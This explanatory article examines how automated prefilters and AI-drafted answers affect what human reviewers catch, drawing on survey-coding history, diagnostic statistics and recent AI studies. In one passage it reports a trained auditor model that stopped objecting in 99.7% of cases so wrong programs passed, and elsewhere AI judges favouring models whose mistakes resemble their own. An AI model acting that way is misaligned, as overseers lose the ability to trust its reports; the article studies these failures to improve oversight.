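# How automated filtering and AI drafts shape what human reviewers notice

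## The review pipeline and what makes a judgement independent

In human review of machine output, people check, correct or approve what a program produces before anyone relies on it. Content platforms, hospitals, translation agencies, statistical offices and AI laboratories all use it. In its older form, a person reads the raw material and judges it. Many current systems add two automatic steps before the person's review. A program selects the items the person will see, and a model proposes an answer for each, which the person accepts or changes. Both steps save labour and affect which errors the person finds.

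Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built a dataset in this way and published the count at every step. The dataset consists of sentence pairs for training programs to recognise whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. GPT-3 Curie, an OpenAI language model, wrote 372,404 pairs. Simple rules removed the obvious failures, mostly pairs of identical sentences, and left 287,241. The researchers then ran a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on the rest and kept the half on which its predictions had varied most during training. Crowdworkers read 118,724 of the surviving pairs, about a third of what the model wrote. Two workers labelled each pair, and each could also reword it or discard it. The finished dataset holds 107,885 pairs, of which 3.54% include a human revision.

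### What the reviewer sees at each stage

The *source material* is everything that might deserve attention, such as the 372,404 pairs or a day's posts on a platform. A reviewer at the end of the pipeline does not see all of it and may not know how large it is.

The *prefilter* is the automatic step that decides which items a human reviewer will see. The reviewer doesn't see the rejected items or, usually, the reasons for rejecting them. Those reasons matter because a filter seldom passes on a representative sample. Liu and colleagues deliberately favoured ambiguous pairs because earlier work had found that such pairs train more robust models. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), a test for AI systems that search for information, began with multiple-choice questions written by a model. To remove easy questions, it discarded every question on which several models all chose the same option, which was about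 70–85% of them. This rule also removes any question on which all the models choose the same *wrong* option, and the three specialists who annotated the remaining questions would have had no chance to notice it.

The prefilter passes on a *queue* of items, and reviewers form their whole impression of the material from that queue. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, started from 30,000 pieces of evidence, and only 3,407 resulting items passed the automatic checks. Two annotators then examined 2,000 of these and found between 97% and 100% of them sound, depending on what they were checking. That is a good result for the items that passed, but it is very little evidence about the process that generated the other 26,593.

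The *draft* is a label, verdict or text that a model produces for a person to accept or correct. A draft that consists only of a proposed label or value is a *suggestion*, or pre-annotation. The reviewer sees the proposed answer but usually not the alternatives that came close. In *WANLI*, workers saw draft sentences without proposed labels. GPT-3 had written each sentence pair from examples of one particular relation, so every pair had an intended label, and the filter had kept equal numbers for each label. The workers called only 15% of the pairs contradictions, from which the researchers learned that GPT-3 had often failed to produce contradictions when asked. Workers who had read "contradiction" beside each of those pairs might have let many of the labels stand, though nobody tested this.

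During *human correction*, the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the draft, but an acceptance doesn't show how closely the reviewer read it. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who could edit model-written answers to patients' questions changed 34 of 144. One reported editing only where there was "strong disagreement". The researchers judged most of the answers good and safe, so many of the 110 unedited ones probably needed no changes, but the number of edits doesn't show which answers were sound and which the doctors merely tolerated.

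The last stage is the *use of the result*, such as training the next model on a label, removing a post, or publishing an office's table. Whoever uses the result learns that a person approved it, but often not what that person was shown.

### Two ways to lose an error

This kind of pipeline can miss an error at two points. The filter can drop an item before a reviewer sees it (selection), or the AI draft can influence how the reviewer judges an item they do see (anchoring). These problems need largely different remedies, because a more careful reviewer cannot recover an item that the filter dropped, and letting more items through the filter does not help a reviewer who trusts the drafts too much.

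Suppose a company receives 1,000 expense claims, and 100 of them are false. *Prevalence* is the share of true cases in a set of items. The "true cases" here are the false claims, so prevalence is 10%. A filter flags 200 claims, including 80 of the false ones. *Recall* is the share of all true cases that are found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Precision is also the prevalence in the queue of flagged claims, so if a reviewer sees only that queue, 40% of the claims they see are false.

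*Anchoring* is relying too heavily on an initial suggestion, such as a value or an answer, when making a later judgement. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes it this way, following the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. For example, if two people leave the same crowded hall and are asked how many people were in it, the one who has just heard "about 50" will tend to give a lower number than the one who has just heard "about 200".

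The losses combine by multiplication. The company catches a false claim only if the filter flags it and the reviewer then recognises it, so

pipeline recall = filter recall × reviewer's detection rate on flagged true cases.

Suppose a model drafts a verdict on each of the 200 flagged claims. Of the 80 false claims, it marks 60 as false and wrongly clears 20. The reviewer keeps the 60 correct verdicts and overturns ten of the 20 wrong ones. The detection rate is then 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and the pipeline's recall is 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70. Thirty false claims get paid, including 20 that the filter missed and ten that the reviewer passed.

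*Undercorrection* is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts, which is 50% for these 80 claims. *Overcorrection* is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects, which is zero here. If *q* is the share of flagged true cases on which the draft is right, and *u* and *o* are the undercorrection and overcorrection on those cases, the detection rate for a yes-or-no verdict is *q*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*). Here that is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Undercorrection differs from anchoring because a reviewer who had never seen the drafts would also have missed some of the ten claims missed here. Only a comparison with such a reviewer shows how many of those misses the drafts caused.

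Because the two rates multiply, even a perfect reviewer could not raise the company's overall rate above the filter's 80%. An audit of the queue alone would report 87.5%, and the auditors would see nothing in it to suggest that the true figure is 70%.

An evaluation can easily leave out the reviewer's detection rate. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a language model to rank entries in two datasets that pair English sentences with formal logic, putting the most likely errors first. It tests the ranking by simulating a "perfect annotator" who corrects every error on sight, which sets the detection rate to 100%. This is a fair way to compare rankings but a poor forecast of what a real team would achieve. In the simulation, accuracy reaches 100% once the annotator has reviewed the whole dataset, whereas a person who catches half of the errors would leave the other half in even after reading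 every entry.

### Why a check must be able to disagree

A second judgement can reveal an error only if it could have differed from the first. A reviewer who approves every draft approves the wrong ones along with the right ones, so their approval is no evidence that a draft is correct, and adding more reviewers like this doesn't help. Most real reviewers fall somewhere between approving everything and judging each draft afresh, and a simple calculation shows how much their position in that range matters.

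Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a checker accepts every correct draft and half of the wrong ones. The checker approves 950 drafts, of which 50 (5.3%) are wrong. If the checker accepts 70% of the wrong drafts, the error rate among approved drafts is 7.2%, not far below the original 10%. Now suppose a second person answers all 1,000 items without seeing the drafts. This person gives the same answer as the draft on 90% of the items where the draft is right, and the same wrong answer on 5% of the items where it is wrong. The person and the drafts agree on 815 items, and only five of those answers (0.6%) are wrong. Someone then has to settle the other 185 items, including 90 where the draft was right.

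An *independent judgement* is one a person makes without seeing the machine's answer or another reviewer's. *Dependent review* is checking an answer while it is in view.

Agreement between reviewers is a common measure of quality, but Beck and colleagues point out that it may overstate quality when several annotators have worked from the same suggestions. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots correct their users, had two native speakers per language label phrases in the replies. Those working on languages other than English started from a lead annotator's labels. Agreement, corrected for chance and with a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for English, 0.80 for German, and between 0.87 and 0.89 for Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The shared starting point may not explain the higher values, since the people and languages also differed and the annotators sometimes changed the labels they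 received. But agreement between annotators who started from the same labels does not show that they would have chosen the same labels independently.

### Dependent and independent verification in survey coding

Statistical offices had this problem decades before language models, with clerks as both drafters and reviewers. When someone writes on a census form that they repair lorries, a coder turns the phrase into a number from a list of occupations, and a second clerk checks the number. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, distinguishes two ways of checking. In *dependent verification*, the verifier sees the first coder's number and decides whether to change it. In *independent verification*, one or more other coders code the same answer without seeing that number, and the final number is chosen by a rule, usually a majority vote. The Swedish office's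 rule of thumb was that dependent verification leaves half of the wrong codes unchanged.

Some evidence supported the rule. In 1967 the office had three especially skilled coders, each working alone, recode 1965 census forms that had already been through dependent verification. It treated the majority code as correct. For an easy variable, a person's relationship to the head of the household, verification had cut the original coders' errors by 53%, from 19 to nine in 1,147 cases. For industry, which needs a three-digit code and had far more errors, verification had cut them by only 34%, from 80 to 53 in 548 cases.

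Lyberg warns that this standard probably makes the verifiers look worse than they were. When the skilled coders split two to one, the study counted an error against anyone who agreed with the minority, although the split may only mean that the case was hard. Even so, no plausible correction for this would raise the 34% close to 100%.

American studies found a similar pattern. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, which covers medical coding at the US National Center for Health Statistics, reports on studies there and at the Census Bureau. Dependent verifiers in some cases accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, but they almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. Their mistakes favoured the code already on the page. This bias also distorts the measurement of quality. Harris considers a plan under which a verifier inspects 90 records from a batch and accepts the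 batch if no more than seven look wrong. When 14% of the codes are wrong, a verifier who catches every error would pass the batch about 5% of the time, while one who misses half of the errors would pass it about 71% of the time.

In their own experiments on this question, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012, *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*) found that control coders missed at least 50% of the errors. They also tested address listing, in which a fieldworker walks through an area and updates an existing list of housing units. Listers added only 81% of the units missing from the list. The two figures come from different tasks and are not directly comparable, but in both tasks workers tended to leave the first version alone. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, which is based on an experiment with repeated listings of the same areas, reports that listers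 also tend not to delete units that should not be there. A bias towards the existing list would explain this failure to delete, which carelessness about additions would not.

Lyberg and colleagues used social psychology to explain why a conscientious clerk would do this. Beck and colleagues later applied the same explanation to AI suggestions and tested it on 2,784 people. With or without a machine, people fall back on rules of thumb to save mental effort, and liking or trusting a source can override their reasoning about what it supplied. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they look for a reason why a strange answer might be right.

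An office may let fewer errors through if its weaker coders check its better ones, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Suppose half of the coders make errors in 10% of cases and the other half in 20%, and that verifiers from either group catch half of the errors in the work they check. When the better coders check the weaker ones, 10% of the codes go out wrong. Reversing the roles lowers that to 5%. Lyberg's office had considered this for two censuses and met resistance from management. The calculation depends on both groups having similar catch rates, which the Swedish evaluations roughly supported.

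Current AI research uses both blind and non-blind checks, sometimes within one project. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) had language models label public comments on US regulations, then checked samples by hand. With the model's label in view, an annotator upheld 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided, or 95%. With the label hidden, the human and the model agreed on 87% of 52 pairs of claims. In another blind check, of 70 cases, the annotator confirmed 80% of the cases in which GPT-5 mini had labelled an agency as borrowing a commenter's wording, and found borrowed wording in most of the cases that the model had labelled otherwise. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap between 95% and the lower figures does not measure anchoring. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the first check, giving it as ten labels for each step of the pipeline in the appendix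 but 50 in the main text. Few readers of the 95% figure would think to look for whether the check was blind, but *DOCKET* does disclose in its appendix that it was no "blind re-annotation".

### The price of independence, and its limits

The main objection to independent verification is its higher cost, which even the statisticians who favoured it acknowledged. Lyberg and colleagues call it more expensive and more complex to run, and note that it makes errors of its own. Dependent checking had already added more than 20% to the cost of coding the 1965 Swedish census. Independent checking needs extra coders and a way to hide the earlier codes. It also slows down feedback, so it takes longer to notice when a coder's work is getting worse. Cost kept Sweden from using it throughout the 1970 census.

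Part of the expense is avoidable. If two coders agree, a third cannot change the majority, so an office can start with two and call in a third only when they differ. Harris found that three independent coders all agreed on the cause of death in about 90% of cases. The health statistics centre cut its spending on measuring the quality of its medical coding by 75% by moving from three coders to two and checking smaller samples, although the smaller samples meant it took longer to notice a real decline. Dependent checking is still useful where coding takes little judgement, as with sex or age, and Harris considered it more effective there than in medical coding.

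The errors are harder to eliminate. In the same work on causes of death, a code that all three coders chose independently was correct 98.5% of the time, but one that only two of the three chose was correct slightly less than 80% of the time. Majorities can also be wrong for a systematic reason. Lyberg repeats an example in which the manual assigns code 111 to one diagnosis, and a later instruction changes it to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading at the first instruction outvote the one who reads on, and the careful coder's answer is recorded as an error. US health officials tested whether weaker coders lower better coders' results in this way and found no such effect, though Lyberg thought it must happen now and then.

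Those two coders had not seen each other's work. Hiding an answer from judges stops it from influencing them, but it doesn't remove whatever else they share, such as a confusing manual or the same bad habit. The same is true of models that check other models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four conditions under which a reviewing model counts as independent: it has no access to the conversation that produced the work, it keeps no memory of earlier rounds of review, it is not subordinate to the model under review, and it is a different model, typically from another developer. The paper warns that a different model may still have learned from much the same data, so whether its errors are less correlated with the first model's needs to be measured rather than assumed.

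## What an automatic filter hides and how random samples reveal it

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 items, and 1,000 of them are true cases, such as posts that break a rule or wrong answers from a chatbot. The filter flags 800 of the true cases along with 1,200 other items.

| | True cases | Other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
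| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The top row is the reviewers' queue, and 40% of the items in it are true cases. If reviewers recognise 90% of these, they find 720, and the pipeline's recall is 72%. The rate at which they recognise true cases may change with the share of true cases in the queue.

Reviewers who read the queue carefully can measure precision, because it compares numbers within the top row. They can't measure recall, which compares numbers within the left-hand column, because they never see the 200 cases the filter missed. If the filter had missed 3,200 cases instead of 200, the queue would contain the same items and precision would still be 40%, but recall would be 20% instead of 80%. Retraining the filter on the reviewers' verdicts would not help tell these situations apart, because none of those verdicts covers an item the filter missed.

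### Reading a sample of the rejected items

The direct remedy is to have people read a random sample of the unflagged items. In the example, 200 of the 98,000 unflagged items are true cases, or about 0.2%, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two on average. The chance that it would contain none is about (1 − 0.00204)^1000, or 13%.

Even if the sample contains no true cases, the team can estimate an upper limit on how many the filter missed. If a share *p* of the unflagged items are true cases, a sample of 1,000 contains none with probability (1 − *p*)^1000. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the upper 95% limit. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the limit at about 3/*n* after *n* items without a case. For 98,000 unflagged items, the limit is about 290 missed cases. The team could then say with 95% confidence that the filter caught at least 73% of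 the true cases, if its count of 800 in the queue is right.

Finding two cases gives an estimate of 196 missed cases, which is almost exactly right, but the 95% interval runs from about 24 to about 710, so the filter's recall could be between 53% and 97%. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 cases and narrow the recall interval to between 73% and 87%. However, reviewers would have to read five times as many items as the queue holds, which is the kind of work the filter was meant to avoid.

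Lawyers face the same trade-off in discovery, where each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Software sets aside the documents it predicts to be irrelevant, and the lawyers read a random sample of them. They call the share of relevant documents among the discards *elusion*. A low elusion rate can be falsely reassuring when the discard pile is large. In the example above, elusion is 0.2%, even though the filter missed one in five true cases.

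### Verification bias in medical testing

Sometimes people check a few unflagged items, but not at random. This is common in medicine, because confirming a disease may take an invasive procedure that doctors mostly reserve for patients with an abnormal screening result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of prostate screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about cancer among men below it. Judging a test only by the patients whose disease status doctors confirmed leads to an error called *verification bias*.

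Cronin and Vickers give an invented example of a programme that scans 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a *sensitivity* (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, compared with three in four of those with abnormal scans. Scaling the biopsy results up to each full group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers sensitivity to 57%. The share of healthy patients with a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%. The uncorrected figures would have made the scan look good at finding cancer and poor at ruling it out, when the reverse was true.

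The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found four cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 63%. With two it would be 77%, with one 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found published results with this weakness. A 2004 study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, and none of them had a case the test had missed. By their calculation, one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. The result of a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases was much steadier. Its sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

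A large study still gives uncertain results if it confirms few missed cases. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive test. They found that the corrected overall score for how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones was about as uncertain as the score from a fully checked study of 100 patients. A filter audit is similarly uncertain when it relies on two cases in a sample of 1,000.

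The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, nothing related to the disease influenced who had a biopsy. If the 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies because of worrying symptoms, five cancers in 40 would overstate the rate among the other 360. A company that estimated its filter's misses from customers' complaints would have a similar problem. Random selection avoids this problem because only chance determines which unflagged items people check.

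Using a weaker check for the unflagged group creates a different bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of a clot appeared later. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, mixing checks in this way can bias the results in either direction. The same would happen in a review pipeline if specialists read the flagged items while less experienced staff skimmed the sample of unflagged ones.

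### Giving suspicious items a higher chance of selection

A simple random sample spends most of its budget on items that are obviously harmless. Many filters give every item a score, and missed cases are likelier among items that scored just below the threshold. A team can sample those more heavily if it records each item's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards:

estimated number of cases = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ

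The sum runs over the items in the sample. *y*ᵢ is 1 if item *i* is a true case and 0 if it isn't, and *π*ᵢ is the item's chance of selection. A case with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 cases. The estimate is right on average because each case enters the sample with probability *π* and then counts 1/*π* times. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. The biopsy correction is an example, since it counts each patient who had a biopsy despite a normal scan as ten patients. The method fails if some items have no chance of selection, so under a rule such as "never sample the lowest scores", the estimate would miss any true cases among those items.

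Suppose that 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged items scored close to the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 missed cases, while the other 90,000 contain 50. A simple random sample of 1,000 gives an estimate with a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 140 cases. Sampling 500 items from each group lowers this to about 106. Sampling 800 from the group near the threshold and 200 from the rest raises it to about 154, because each case found in the larger group then adds 450 to the estimate.

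Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. An item's weight in the daily draw is its view count multiplied by a risk score from the platform's safety models. The platform adds a small constant to the score so that any item can be drawn, and it assigns a typical score to items that have none. The scores affect only which items enter the sample and are never used as labels. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

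In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, including the risk score in the weights narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Giving the score too much influence, by using its fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Making the score much worse at separating violations from harmless content widened the interval by 63% but kept the average estimate within 0.3% of the true value, so a poor score makes the estimate less certain without biasing it.

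A language model that can also process images labels most of Pinterest's sample, following a written policy that specialists have reviewed. The platform began with GPT-4-class models and has since moved to newer ones. Before it introduces a measurement, it compares the model's labels with a reference set labelled by policy specialists and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the measurement is in use, it sends a random part of each day's sample to people. On the reference sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy.

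Small labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If *θ* is the true prevalence, *r* the model's recall and *f* the share of harmless content that it wrongly labels as violating, then

measured prevalence = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

When 0.1% of views go to violations and the model mislabels 0.1% of harmless content as violating, about half of the measured violations are false, and the measured prevalence is nearly double the true one. Missing 10% of the real violations lowers the measured prevalence by only a tenth. If both error rates are known, the true prevalence is (measured prevalence − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), where *r* is the share of real violations the model catches and *f* is the share of harmless content it mislabels. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between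 the model and human reviewers nears the smallest change it wants to detect. It keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much these errors matter in practice. The reference set also can't reveal a kind of violation that the specialists themselves fail to recognise.

### When the missed items differ from the ones found

Dobi and colleagues worry mainly about false positives, but Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, audited a set of AI-labelled records and found that misses caused most of the bias. The records were 35,618 LinkedIn job postings, used to study how much more remote jobs pay. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, labelled each posting as fully remote or not. The usual check is to read some of the flagged postings, and the model would have passed it, since about 95% of its flags were right according to the postings' own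 text. But it missed 2,637 (55%) of the 4,787 postings that employers had marked as remote.

Pay differed by 0.086 log points, or about 9%, between flagged and unflagged postings in similar jobs. The gap was 0.150 when the comparison used the employers' own marks instead. Farahat then removed one kind of error at a time, treating the employers' marks as correct. Removing the false positives moved the estimate slightly further from 0.150, to 0.077, while removing the misses raised it to 0.153. An estimate based on the audit, which did not assume the employers' marks were correct, was about 0.14, so the original 0.086 was nearly 40% too low.

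The misses biased the estimate so much because they were systematic. The model tended to catch remote jobs whose short postings said so at the top, and to miss those whose long descriptions mentioned it once. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, and the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than the caught ones in the same group of postings. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, the estimate rose to 0.128. About two thirds of the bias came from which postings the model missed, and a third from how many. Reading the missed postings revealed this pattern, which even an accurate estimate of recall would not have shown.

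The data also include a real case where a low elusion rate was misleading. Among the 10% of postings least likely to be remote, only 44 of 3,536 unflagged postings (1.2%) were remote, but those 44 made up 73% of all the remote jobs in that group.

Only about 27% of the remote job postings that the model missed stated that the job was remote. About 51% did not mention remote work, and the rest described hybrid or on-site work. Better analysis of the text could not have recovered the postings in that 51%, but many of them listed their location only as "United States", in a field that the model had not received. Postings with that location were almost always remote, and a rule that labelled them as remote raised the share of remote jobs caught from 45% to 72%.

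For the audit, a language model and a person read 650 postings, drawn from both the flagged and the unflagged side, with the pay hidden. Each posting's weight in the result reflected its chance of selection. If the first round of reading found no errors in a group, Farahat used the rule-of-three limit as the group's error rate instead of zero, so that the group would still get its share of the second round.

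Farahat and Pinterest disagree less than it seems because they measure different things. Pinterest estimates how common something is, and a few false positives among millions of harmless items can badly distort that estimate. Farahat compares two groups, so his result depends on whether the missed cases resemble the caught ones. He agrees that false positives usually do more harm when cases are rare and errors are random. If 3% of jobs were remote and the model missed half of them at random, misses would have to outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1 to do equal damage. If the missed jobs differed in pay from the caught ones by half the true gap, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 would be enough. These results come from one dataset and one small model, so they don't show which kind of error matters more elsewhere. To find out, an audit has to read both items the filter caught and items it passed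 over.

### Reviewing unflagged AI answers at a fixed random rate

The audits described so far measure a filter without changing it. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose making random review part of AI training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and a second, the auditor, flags answers it classes as wrong. A judge, which could be a person or a more expensive automated procedure, then rules on every flagged answer and on a random selection of unflagged ones, each chosen with a fixed probability *ρ*. The random draw happens only after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model has access to it.

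One of their experiments shows why unflagged answers need attention. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B under a fixed set of rewards, one to write programs (the solver) and the other to look for bugs (the auditor). As correct programs became more common, the auditor gained less from inspecting them, and at one point in training it declined to object in 99.7% of cases, so wrong programs passed unnoticed. Anyone who looked only at the flagged programs would have seen a nearly empty queue, just as they would if the solver were nearly perfect. Under the proposed scheme, every submitted answer has a probability of at least *ρ* of reaching the judge, and both models can lose reward when random review exposes an error.

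The estimator is again inverse-probability weighting, with a weight of 1 for flagged answers and 1/*ρ* for unflagged ones. Suppose the auditor flags 500 of 10,000 answers and *ρ* is 2%. The judge would see about 190 of the 9,500 unflagged answers, and if three of them are wrong, the estimate is 150 missed errors. A single missed error has only a 2% chance of reaching the judge, but if the solver makes the same mistake 100 times and the auditor never flags it, the judge has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. Random review is therefore much better at exposing repeated mistakes than isolated ones. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody should record an unreviewed answer as verified, which would be easy to do if a database stores "no objection" as "correct".

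They acknowledge the scheme's limits. A low *ρ* makes the estimate unstable, and the estimate reflects the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. Some chance of exposure also doesn't ensure that training discourages errors. The penalty must outweigh any reward the solver gets from a persuasive wrong answer, and the incentive can reverse if the auditor flags correct answers more often than wrong ones. The random-review scheme is a proposal that they did not include in their experiments, which checked programs by running tests on them.

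### When the filter and the generator make the same mistakes

A filter that is a language model may fail on the same items that the generating model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 100,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 10,000 wrong. An equally accurate second model answers the same questions, and the filter flags every item on which the two disagree. The table compares the results when the models' errors are independent with the results when the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions that the first got wrong.

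| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct answers flagged | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Precision of the filter | 50% | 50% |
| Recall of the filter | 90% | 40% |

Precision is the same in both columns, so nobody could detect the overlap from the reviewers' verdicts. The queue would hold 8,000 items instead of 18,000, but a manager could easily take that as evidence that the first model was working well.

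Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much real models overlap in this way. They started from an existing measure called *error consistency*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree by chance: if their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that is possible:

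(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the overlapping column of the table, the models are both right or both wrong on 92% of questions, so the result is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. With independent errors, it is zero. For questions with more than two options, Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Their version, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

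They applied it to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not distort the result. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. Buying the filter from another company therefore protects less against shared mistakes than it seems to.

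In a further experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Real differences in accuracy explained part of this, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model, 41% to 51%.

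These results come from 2024 judges, and newer models may differ. The experiments show only a correlation, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. The similarity scores cover only multiple-choice questions, where a mistake in the answer key would also make two good models appear to share an error. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficult questions explained the trend and found that similarity was only slightly higher on them. Their measure describes overlap relative to accuracy, so as models improve, the number of shared mistakes can fall even while the proportion of mistakes that are shared grows.

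A random sample of unflagged items shows how much the models' errors overlap, which the queue hides. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 wrong answers if the errors were independent and about 65 if they overlapped. This works only if the sample's readers can recognise those errors. A third model with similar weaknesses might pass most of the 65, which is a reason to have people label at least part of the sample without seeing any model's answer. Overlap also makes sampling by the filter's score less efficient, because the shared mistakes will tend to have low scores. They would seldom enter the sample, and each one that did would count as hundreds in the estimate.

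## How the share of true cases in a queue changes detection

In the previous section's example, true cases made up 1% of the items entering the filter and 40% of the resulting queue. A reviewer therefore sees a true case every two or three items instead of once in a hundred. How often true cases appear changes how readily people flag items, so a detection rate measured on one mix of items may not hold for another.

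### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

*Signal detection theory* is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It has separate measures for how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart and how much evidence they want before saying yes. In the standard model, each item gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Impressions from harmless items vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Impressions from true cases have the same spread around a higher average. The distance between the two averages is called sensitivity, written *d′*. The symbol avoids confusion with the medical use of "sensitivity" to mean recall.

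The reviewer flags every item whose impression is stronger than a threshold called the *decision criterion*. A stricter criterion leads to fewer false alarms and more misses but doesn't change *d′*.

The best place for the criterion depends on prevalence. If the chance that an item is a true case is *q*, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × the cost of a false alarm, and passing it has an expected cost of *q* × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the prior odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prevalence, times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the impression is from a true case than from a harmless item. So an ideal observer, meaning one who keeps total cost as low as possible, flags an item when its likelihood ratio exceeds

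β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

This puts the threshold at *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′* on the scale of impressions. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, β is 99 and the threshold is 3.3 at 1% prevalence. The ideal observer then detects only about 10% of the true cases and flags about 0.05% of the harmless items. At 40% prevalence, β is 1.5 and the threshold drops to 1.2, so detection rises to about 79% and false alarms to about 11%, with no change in the reviewer's eyesight, training or care.

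If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an ideal observer reviewing 10,000 items with 100 true cases will miss 90% of those cases and make about 95 errors in total. Flagging nothing would result in 100 errors, and using the best threshold for an evenly split queue would result in nearly 1,600, almost all of them false alarms.

Misses and false alarms are seldom equally harmful. A missed cancer, for example, is far worse than an unnecessary second examination. The table shows what happens if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

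| Prevalence | Equal costs: detected | Equal costs: false alarms | Miss costs 20 times as much: detected | Miss costs 20 times as much: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 58% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 79% | 11% | 99% | 62% |

With the heavier penalty for a miss, filtering looks worthwhile. The filter in the example removed a fifth of the true cases, but the pipeline would still catch 79% of the total, compared with 58% for a reviewer who read everything, and would raise far fewer false alarms.

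That calculation favors the filter by assuming that *d′* stays at 2 inside the queue. The harmless items in a queue are the ones the filter wrongly flagged, and if they look suspicious to people for the same reasons, *d′* will be lower. At a *d′* of 1, with 40% prevalence and equal costs, the ideal observer detects 54% of the cases instead of 79%.

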